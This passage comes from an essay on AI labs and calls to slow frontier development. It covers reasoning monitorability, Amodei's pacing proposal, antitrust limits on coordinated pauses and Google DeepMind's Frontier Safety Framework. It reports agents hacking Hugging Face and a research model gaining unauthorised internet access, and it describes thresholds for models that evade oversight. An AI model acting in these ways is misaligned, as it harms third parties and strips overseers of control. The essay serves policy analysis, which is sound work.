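Developers do not have to keep the notes in words. A model could instead pass long lists of numbers, known in the field as "neuralese", from one step to the next. These can carry more information than a sentence, but people cannot read them directly. Two weeks before the institute opened, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

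Google DeepMind's Shah, Dragan, Legg, Nanda and Krakovna had earlier co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which warned that the ability to monitor AI reasoning might be fragile. The paper acknowledged that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. It asked developers to "consider" how their decisions affect monitorability, a mild request, since a lab can consider the effect and go ahead anyway.

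Later proposals are easier to check. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, recommends norms such as publishing evaluations of how well people can monitor a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses a broader idea of monitoring that includes a system's actions and outputs as well as its reasoning. If an agent's reasoning becomes unreadable, its actions will still leave traces, but an overseer may then discover a plan only after the agent has started to carry it out.

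The argument applies to Gemini as much as to Astra, since Gemini models also reason in a chain of thought. Outsiders can't easily tell how readable that reasoning is, because in May 2025 Google began showing developers summaries of Gemini 2.5 models' reasoning instead of the raw text. A summary can be clear even when the reasoning behind it is not. Google had commercial reasons for the change, since competitors can train their own models on raw reasoning, but it left Google's own staff to judge whether the reasoning was still readable. Dragan's position gives her some influence over that judgment, but the essay does not bind Google.

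Keeping reasoning readable could become another practice that each lab follows only if the others do. If unreadable reasoning made OpenAI's models more capable, Google would be under pressure to copy it, and outsiders might learn of the change only from a leak. Hassabis's July plan would have testers check for readable reasoning, which would help if every frontier lab had to take part. Google could publish monitorability tests with each new Gemini model without waiting for the others. That would take some staff time and might reveal an embarrassing result, but it would not delay releases much.

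## September 2026: what happened when rival labs also called for slowing

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX's AI arm and OpenAI all backed slowing AI development. Hassabis agreed with them that evening. Five weeks earlier he had become chair of Google DeepMind, a role without day-to-day control of Gemini. In January, as chief executive, he had said he thought he would support a pause if everyone joined. That condition was now closer to being met than ever before, but his rivals were offering something weaker than a pause, and Google kept releasing Gemini models that autumn.

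### Nine hours on a Saturday

Attitudes in the industry had been changing for weeks. The previous Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that an all-out race "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who did not think they could safely slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone.

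According to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei moved first, publishing a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time that called on the industry to pace itself. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, which now owns the lab formerly called xAI, quoted the essay and added "Dario is right". Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

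Hassabis posted at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details still needed work.

Berkowitz counts this as the four biggest labs endorsing a slower pace. That is generous to Google, because its endorsement consisted of two sentences from someone who no longer ran the lab. Neither Pichai nor Kavukcuoglu appears in the account.

The timing is also a reason for some caution, because a lab chief under political pressure might endorse a slower pace whether or not he meant to slow down. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others.

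### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI is doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second is that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

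He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes that even an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

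His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab lets a team of outside evaluators work inside the company.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

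According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Similarly, bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Huamani reports that OpenAI has done so too.

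In his essay, Amodei proposes slowing "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", including unreleased ones, whereas Constantin described the proposal as slowing releases. Amodei also writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He limits how far democracies should slow by themselves to the size of the American lead over China. If they slow by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. If American labs are six months ahead, as Hassabis estimated in January, they can delay their progress by only six months in total before the lead is gone. If they cut their speed by half while Chinese labs continue at full speed, that takes a year, in which the Americans make six months' worth of progress and the Chinese make twelve. If they cut their speed by only a quarter, the lead lasts two years.

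With a six-month lead, a slowdown in the democracies alone can't provide the year or two Amodei hopes for. He would need China to slow down too, or the American lead to grow, which helps explain why he also wants to keep restricting chip exports. This calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese labs depend heavily on following Western ones, because then they would also slow down.

### What Hassabis did and did not endorse

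Hassabis did not say which details needed work or promise that Google would admit evaluators, and he proposed no rate, date or limit for Gemini. Legg was similarly noncommittal in an interview that week.

There are good reasons to think Hassabis meant what he said about the direction. When he refused to sign the 2023 pause letter, he objected that nobody would have monitored the pause, and putting evaluators inside every lab would address that objection fairly directly. Amodei's third step also resembles the international cooperation that Hassabis has wanted for years.

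The second step fits less well with Hassabis's view in January that a pause by the West alone would be useless. Amodei thinks a slowdown in the democracies is worthwhile even before China agrees to anything, provided the US keeps its lead. Hassabis may have changed his mind, seen a slower pace as different enough from a pause, or considered this one of the details.

Admitting outside evaluators was the easiest first step for Google, because a lab can do it without its rivals doing anything and without holding back a model. The main risks are leaks and outsiders finding something embarrassing. Huamani names only Anthropic and OpenAI as having made the commitment. Hassabis could not order Google to join them from his new position, but he could have said publicly that he wanted it to.

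### The January condition, party by party

Chang had asked Hassabis about a pause that all the big AI companies were willing to join, and Hassabis extended the condition to the whole world in his answer. The table shows where the main parties stood by early December 2026.

| Party | Position on slowing together | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For pacing, against a pause | Begun working with embedded evaluators |
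| OpenAI | For pacing, which it says does not mean stopping | Committed to evaluators; stopped its most advanced training for 11 days |
| SpaceX's AI arm | Musk backed Amodei's essay | No known slowdown |
| Meta | Against | Signed the White House's voluntary accord |
| Chinese labs | No known support | No known slowdown |
| US government | Prefers that companies police themselves | Signed the accord; opposed an antitrust exemption |
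| Chinese government | No known agreement to slow | An incident hotline with the United States |

Anthropic had come closest to Hassabis's position. In June its in-house institute wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", as Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. That is Hassabis's conditional support with verification added. But in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic, the rival most eager to slow down, no longer seemed to want the kind of pause Chang had described.

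It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic has slowed at all. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. This doesn't prove that Amodei broke his word, since he had warned that progress would still seem fast. Altman likewise promised only that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Without a published estimate of how fast it would otherwise have gone, a lab could double its speed and still say it was pacing itself.

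OpenAI went a little further than Altman's posts. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote a few days before Amodei's essay that the company would advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". In an interview that summer, Musk said he preferred to have competitors spend a week or two testing one another's new models, because they have an incentive to keep each other honest. This could catch a dangerous model, but a review that short would hardly slow the field.

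Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every lab already has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at whatever pace that requires, and that companies face significant liability if they cause harm. The liability argument is reasonable for harms that a court can assign to one company and that the company can afford, but it is weak for the disaster Amodei describes, in which the damage could exceed what any lab could pay.

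Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, also opposed the push to slow down. He said "the market forces are already there" and saw no need for new laws or regulations. He thought each company should pace itself until it was confident that the market would appreciate its product. A real slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's sales. That doesn't make him wrong, but customers can only reject products they have seen, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

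Nadella took a middle position. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but said "a handful of entities" must not control the process. Microsoft's support therefore depends on a wider group joining. That would make an agreement fairer, but it would also take longer to reach.

In September, Berkowitz saw no comparable change of attitude in China. That assessment may have since become a little too pessimistic. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Amodei's sequel also notes that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't require either of them to slow AI development.

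Taken literally, the condition was far from met. Hassabis's milder wish in January, for a slightly slower pace with "some coordination", was much closer to being met, because three of Google's main rivals had publicly backed a slower pace within three hours of one another. Google had willing partners if it wanted to explore an agreement with them. Meta's refusal would have been a serious problem only if Meta could catch up while the other four slowed.

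### Sacks's dare

Late on 12 September, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing themselves immediately, without government involvement. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for slowing would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop".

The dare is a useful test of sincerity, but a sincere lab could still fail it. In an assurance game, a lab that prefers a joint slowdown will keep racing if it expects its rivals to race. Sacks also promoted the argument that Saturday that slowing would let China catch up, so he was daring the labs to do something he thought would hurt the United States.

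It would be fairer to ask labs for steps they can reasonably take alone. Anthropic's commitment to evaluators meets that standard, and so does OpenAI's, provided both companies give the evaluators the access they promised. Sacks did not name Google, but the same standard applies to it.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree on a pace

If Pichai, Altman and Amodei signed a deal not to train larger models for six months, they would be taking a serious legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, and as Felstead points out, a joint pause is in form an agreement among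 competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

Saying that the pause is for safety might not help. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more charitably, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the deal. But a company's lawyers still have to plan for years of litigation and for damages of three times the proven loss. The federal government couldn't fully reassure them either, because state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

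The risk the labs run depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, if Google found that a new Gemini model could carry out dangerous cyberattacks, it would stop work on the model and notify the other labs, which would stop work on similar models until somebody had investigated and reduced the danger.

If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but Google has no assurance that OpenAI will stop too. A contract requiring them all to stop would give Google that assurance, but it carries the most legal risk. As a compromise, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although a failed test at Google would still keep an OpenAI product off the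 market.

To make a pause hold, the labs would want notification duties, inspections and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff could use all of these to prove that they had an agreement. Even a public promise can be legally risky if it is precise enough. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a public earnings call to invite its rival to collude on prices. Regulators seem unlikely to treat Hassabis's vague answer at Davos that way. But the legal risk would be greater if Google announced that it would hold back its next model until March provided OpenAI did the same.

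Nine days after the posts of 12 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. Four executives agreeing with a public essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because courts generally require more than rivals behaving alike. But the suit puts Google in an awkward position, because its simplest defence would be that it never agreed to slow down.

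AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

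The two requests fit together, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. Regulation would bind companies like Meta that don't want to join, and an exemption would let the willing ones start before Congress acts. The stronger objection is that a broad exemption could let companies hold back cheaper products or agree on prices while claiming to act for safety.

Felstead, who supports making a coordinated pause possible, does not want a general exemption either. He suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors, say when courts should judge a pause by the rule of reason. Anthropic had already asked regulators for this kind of guidance, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Felstead had argued earlier, in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), that policymakers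 already had the tools to remove labs' fears. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether existing law could already accommodate a coordinated slowdown.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring frontier labs to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

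Antitrust law is therefore a good reason for Google not to sign a private agreement on the pace of AI development. But Google could admit evaluators or publish its own limit without an agreement with anyone, so antitrust law is a weak reason for not doing either.

### OpenAI's pause

Eight days after Altman endorsed pacing, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It had announced an earlier two-week pause of some training in August.

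OpenAI paused because its containment had failed, not because its rivals had agreed to pause too. The 11-day pause weakens the claim that a leading lab can't stop alone, but only for short pauses, since 11 days is about 6% of a six-month lead. A lab could probably make up much of that time by working on data and code during the pause.

OpenAI's customers may not have noticed the pause. On 29 September, in the middle of it, the company held its developer conference and launched a wide range of products, including a new personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Judging by that week's launches alone, OpenAI appeared to be speeding up.

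There is no public sign that Google DeepMind paused any of its training in response. It had no obligation to, and a containment failure at OpenAI might not have revealed a weakness at Google. But Amodei had argued that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. For Google, that could have meant publishing how it isolates its test environments and how quickly it can shut down a training run.

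### The White House accord

On the day of OpenAI's conference, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Pichai was among the executives who met the president, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Google's signature is therefore a company commitment, unlike Hassabis's post.

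The accord commits the companies to oversight, which they can provide without slowing down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu reports that the one-page text provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding". It refers only vaguely to possible future laws.

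Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, were able to sign because the accord did not require them to slow down.

The White House added deadlines on 3 December, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Google could meet both deadlines without changing the schedule for training its next model. The auditors may still be useful for a later slowdown, because an agreement on pace needs people who already know how to check what a lab is doing. Their usefulness depends on whether Google gives them the continuous access that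 Amodei wants for evaluators or lets them visit once a year.

### Hassabis's warning about premature rules

Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal in October that premature laws would probably be worse than none, 澎湃新闻 reported. Three months earlier, he had proposed a standards body whose tests could become compulsory.

The two positions are compatible if he was warning against detailed technical rules. The July plan leaves the tests to experts, so Congress could pass a short law giving the body its authority without having to understand how to test a model for deception.

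They are harder to reconcile if he was warning against any early legislation. In July he thought formal requirements could "quickly follow" the voluntary stage, and the body would need a law behind it to keep a failing model off the market. He has also said that AGI could be two to three years away. If Congress took two years to understand the issue well enough to be confident about the rules, the rules might arrive at the same time as AGI or after it.

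His remarks also differed somewhat from the position of Amodei, whose path he had called right a month earlier. Amodei wanted governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. In his November sequel, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing, the embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Those speed limits could affect Google a good deal. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu, who heads Hassabis's former division, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Amodei wanted to limit this process and gave it as his first reason for slowing down. Hassabis could support Amodei's direction even while Kavukcuoglu credited the process for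 the division's progress.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) also reports them saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

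Outsiders could check this more easily than a general promise to go slower, because they would only need to measure the model and compare the result with the limit, without knowing how fast the lab could have gone. But the labs need a measure they all trust, and Pachocki suggested perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word in a passage a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. If that probability improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. In general, for a passage of *N* words (in practice, word fragments) to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). Under a limit of this kind, a lab could not let its model's perplexity fall below an agreed number until it had shown that its safeguards were good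 enough.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a lab that had reached the limit could keep making its model more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

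This is a serious objection to using perplexity alone. The labs could combine it with tests of what models can do, such as how much AI research they complete unaided, although developers can train for those tests too. Still, within five days two competitors had moved from agreeing that they should slow down to arguing about how to measure a slowdown, and one had published data.

Google DeepMind does not seem to have replied to the proposal by 5 December, but it had had less than a week to do so. It could respond by publishing the same figures for Gemini, without slowing its work or needing any agreement with its rivals. No proposal or commitment since September yet limits how fast Google may train a more capable Gemini.

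## What Google's Frontier Safety Framework says about stopping

Google DeepMind has had a written policy on dangerous models, the Frontier Safety Framework, since May 2024. The current version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. Google may not release a dangerous model until an internal review has accepted the remaining risk, and some models also need this review before certain uses inside the company. But Google can keep training a dangerous model as long as it judges that it has secured the model well enough against theft. No rule in the framework depends on how close AGI is.

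### The thresholds

Google built the framework around "critical capability levels". Each is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular kind of severe harm if it had no safeguards. Three concern misuse: helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

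The other two levels concern AI research, so they are the most relevant to slowing AI development. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

Version 3.1 added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. It has two levels. One covers weapons, and a model reaches the other when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

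### From a test to a decision

Google promises to assess a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it may skip this for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, because a model might improve past the critical level before the next assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level, consults experts as needed and draws up a response plan, which will usually include more safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it can move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company that is late with a release could also do it for convenience.

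Once a model reaches a critical level, staff develop safeguards, try to break them and write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" inside Google must approve different things depending on the type of threshold and what Google wants to do with the model.

| What Google wants to do | After a misuse threshold | After an AI research threshold |
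|---|---|---|
| Train the model further | Adequate security | Adequate security |
| Let staff use it for ordinary work | Adequate security | Adequate security |
| Let staff use it for high-risk work, such as automating AI research | Adequate security | Adequate security and an approved safety case |
| Release it outside Google | Adequate security and an approved safety case | Adequate security and an approved safety case |

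Security here means stopping anyone from stealing or tampering with the model's weights. Google says explicitly that the other safeguards are not a condition for "further development". This is fairly easy to defend for misuse, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, and more training may make the model safe to release. It is harder to defend for a model that might cause harm by itself. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, before any customer was involved.

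Google can also relax the security condition. It recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND, but it can decide that a lower level is adequate, for example because that level matches what other developers do for similar models.

### The hold on development in version 1.0

The first version came closer to a rule about pausing. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described it as exploratory and planned to have it fully in place by early 2025. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, if a model reached the warning thresholds before its safeguards were ready, Google would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, so that no model reached a critical level unprotected. Google could therefore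 respond without pausing development. Version 3.1 has no equivalent provision.

In 2024 Google DeepMind also aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a lab's effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would run those tests about every nine months, even on models it never meant to sell. Version 3.1 sets no such interval and ties the promised full assessment to a model's first external release, so a model that stays inside Google could go much longer without one.

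METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of policies like this in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, lists the conditions for halting development as one element and the conditions for halting deployment as another.

Google has strengthened other parts of the framework. Version 2.0, in February 2025, added the risk that a model might deliberately undermine human control. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 that September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. That version added the manipulation threshold and extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. This was an improvement because a lab can greatly speed up its own research with a model it never releases. Version 3.1 then raised the recommended security for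 all three misuse thresholds. The framework now covers more dangers and more uses than it did in 2024, but it no longer includes the sentence about putting development on hold.

### What Google says about other developers

Version 2.0 added a condition much like the one Hassabis later attached to a pause. Google wrote that it might adopt the framework's protocols only if other organisations in the field adopted similar ones (text reproduced in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). Taken literally, this made the whole framework conditional, including the tests.

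That clause is absent from version 3.1, but the reasoning behind it remains. Google DeepMind writes that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For the automation threshold, it recommends very strong security, which "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". These claims are about how effective the measures are, so Google could believe them and still protect its own models whatever its rivals did.

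A less prominent passage with more practical effect allows Google to consider which models are already public when it decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough for a release. Google reasons that if another public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, the risk added by releasing its own "is likely low".

This is right about a single release. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, withholding Gemini won't prevent many attacks. But suppose the rival later wants to fix its safeguards, which would mean losing some speed and annoying customers. It could then point to Gemini and conclude that the fix would achieve little, and Google could keep pointing to the rival. Google can use the passage to justify following whichever capable lab is least careful, though not to justify being first, since the passage applies only to models that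 are already public.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if everyone joined. The worst outcome of that position was that the others would refuse and Google would carry on as before. Under the framework, careless rivals can also lead Google to reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. Hassabis warned about this sort of race to the bottom at Stanford that June.

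Google published version 3.1 of the framework three months after Davos, while Hassabis was still chief executive. It does not mention a joint pause, though it would have been a natural place to state what Google would do if the other labs agreed to one. Hassabis's July plan goes further than the framework because it includes a clause about coordinating a slowdown.

### If Gemini began to speed up AI research

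Suppose that in March 2027 Google finds that a new Gemini model has doubled the pace of Google's AI research. Suppose also that its rivals have similar models with weak safeguards and poor security.

The model would have reached the acceleration level. Google might learn this from its own records of progress, which the framework allows it to use alongside tests. But researchers would already have been using the model for some time by then, because this threshold depends on what people have done with a model and the results. The alert threshold is supposed to give earlier warning, but whether it does depends on where Google sets it.

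To keep using the model for AI research, Google would need an approved safety case. Its staff might argue that they monitor everything the model does, that it can't reach sensitive systems, and that it has shown no sign of sabotaging their work. If the reviewers were not convinced, the framework seems to require Google to stop using the model this way, even if every rival carried on. Rivals' weak safeguards would not obviously help Google's case. The framework lists other companies' public models as a factor in judging misuse but not in judging AI research, although it offers both lists only as examples.

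This rule is the closest the framework comes to a unilateral slowdown. Without the model, Google's research might return to roughly its old pace. The rule is fairly close to Legg's remark in September 2026 that capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls, and it is stricter than anything Hassabis has promised in an interview.

The framework would not stop the training, though. Google could go on improving the same model while its staff worked on the safety case, and could use older models for its research in the meantime. The framework recommends security level 3 at this threshold, which may include measures to prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone. Since its rivals' security is poor in this example, Google could also judge its existing security adequate because it was at least as good as theirs.

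If a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google would aim to share information with the authorities. Google DeepMind (2025) first announced this aim with version 2.0 of the framework. Sharing the information might lead a government to step in, but Google does not promise to share it, and Google decides whether the risk is serious enough to report.

### Which thresholds Gemini models have reached

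Until late 2025, Google's reports described models that set off alerts without reaching a critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Fortune (2025) noted was first released without a key safety report, crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported an alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google released the model with added precautions. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, also crossed the cyber alert threshold but reached no critical level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

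Google was more careful with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026, it said it would withhold the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) reports that the first users were vetted cyber defenders, who got access without the usual guardrails. Google said the model had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for everyone.

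Google held back a finished model for 13 days without asking its rivals to do the same. The delay gave defenders some time to find and fix flaws before attackers could use the model. Google did not have to stop training anything, and the delay was much shorter than what people usually mean by slowing down as AGI nears.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

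In late November, Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, which seems at odds with slowing development. The News International also linked it to a faster launch schedule.

Both accounts can be true. AI might contribute a lot to each new model while overall progress stays near its old rate, perhaps because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The situation may also have changed since October. But Kavukcuoglu's remark is close enough to the wording of the acceleration threshold that Google ought to explain why the model has or hasn't crossed it.

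The framework gives no figure for "substantially". If a measure of AI progress that used to rise by 10 points a year now rose by 13, with AI tools responsible for two of the extra points and new chips for the third, Google would have to decide whether a 20% speed-up from AI was substantial. If it said yes, it would need a safety case before using its own best research tools, so it has a motive to say no. It is also hard to separate the effect of AI from that of more chips, and outsiders could hardly challenge Google's answer without its internal records.

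### Who decides

The best criticism of the framework is about its reliance on Google's own judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but calls the new governance section "thin" and finds little external accountability. That section is a single paragraph that refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". It doesn't name a committee or person who can block a model, or explain what happens if the safety reviewers and the head of Gemini disagree.

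Version 2.0 named internal councils that would review response plans, including an AGI Safety Council led by Legg, but version 3.1 does not name them. The omission has mattered more since the August 2026 reshuffle, because readers of the framework can't tell whether Legg, Kavukcuoglu or someone at Google's headquarters would make the final decision.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework seems to imply that the science is too young for fixed rules. It acknowledges that assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". This position has some merit, since a rigid rule written in 2024 could have halted work on a harmless model because of a badly designed test.

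But uncertainty about the tests is also a reason to let outsiders check the results. Google has begun to do this for misuse. The Argon report has a section on independent external testing for each of the three misuse risks. It has no such section in its assessment of AI research, where Google's own records matter most and where a finding against the company would slow it down the most. Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to, could fill that gap at Google if they were allowed to see those records.

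### No trigger for AGI

The automation level is the closest the framework comes to a threshold for AGI. Hassabis's definition of AGI is much broader, so a model could replace a Google research team long before it met his definition. In principle, the first AGI might also fall short of the automation level if it were very expensive to run, because that level requires costs roughly comparable to those of the human team.

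If a model reached the automation level, Google would have to protect it with stronger security. Google would also need a safety case before releasing the model or using it to automate AI research, but could still train the model's successor.

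## The record of Gemini releases

Google's safety framework lets Google decide the pace of development almost entirely for itself, and the company's release dates are the easiest public evidence of that pace. Google released eight top-tier Gemini models between December 2023 and early December 2026. There is no clear sign of a slowdown after any of Hassabis's statements, and from mid-July 2026 Google released new models of all sizes more than three times as often as before.

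### Counting the models

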